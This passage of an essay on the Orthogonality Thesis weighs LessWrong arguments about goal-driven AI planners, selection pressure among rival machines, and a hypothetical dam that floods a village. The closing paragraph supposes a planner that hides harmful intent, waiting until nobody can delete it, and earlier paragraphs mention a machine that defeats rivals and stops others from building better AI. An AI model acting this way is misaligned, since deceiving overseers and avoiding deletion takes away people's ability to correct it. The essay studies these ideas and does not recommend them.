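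Heylighen is right that no machine could check every plan, but the filter that narrows them down doesn't have to consist of moral values. Go programs learn which moves look promising and ignore nearly all the others, though their only goal is to win. The real world is much more varied than a Go board, so a planner would need a far richer sense of what matters, but that sense could still come from experience of what has produced more electricity. The planner would also need to remove only enough obstacles to finish the dam, not all of them.

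Training might also limit what a machine will do to reach its goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that Hume's separation of facts from values may protect a machine's final goal from moral criticism, but argues that it gives less protection to the way the machine pursues that goal. A machine could have electricity as its final goal and still refuse to drown anyone to get it. This would make it much safer, though a defender of the thesis would say that refusing to drown people had become one of its final goals.

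### What competition would favour

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong post by lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind. It denies that such a machine would keep a pointless goal while improving itself and competing with others. As its picture of the world changed, the machine would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip. It would also have to reject improvements that threatened its goal, and defend itself against rivals that wanted only to become more capable. These disadvantages might make it lose, and lumpenspace expects the winners to value intelligence itself.

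If this is right, it counts against the independence claim. It matters less to the strong form, which is about how hard it would be for someone who fully understood intelligence to design such a mind, not about which minds would win a fight. The extra work of protecting a goal would matter to the strong form if it made the paperclip maximiser much less capable, but the post doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

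The prediction about the winners is also doubtful. One commenter points out that ants are very successful without being very intelligent, and that many simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. lumpenspace answers that ants are not competing with humans to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. But thinking takes time and energy, so competition should favour only as much thinking as is worth that time and energy. A machine could also treat intelligence as a means, and work just as hard to improve itself as a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake.

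According to lumpenspace, the best objection is that a machine with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once, because after defeating all its rivals it could stop anyone else from building a better machine. lumpenspace replies that the machine would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its successors. That seems true, but it doesn't show that the machine's goal would change.

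Competition would not protect the village anyway, because a machine that valued intelligence above everything else could dam the river to power more computers. Lumpenspace doesn't expect the winners to care whether humans survive.

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, another essay on the thesis, suggests that if AI improved slowly, people could select for friendly systems by deleting every one that tried to do something harmful, provided the systems were not deceptive. A planner that could predict the effects of its actions on itself would predict that flooding the village would get it deleted, and it might wait until nobody could delete it.
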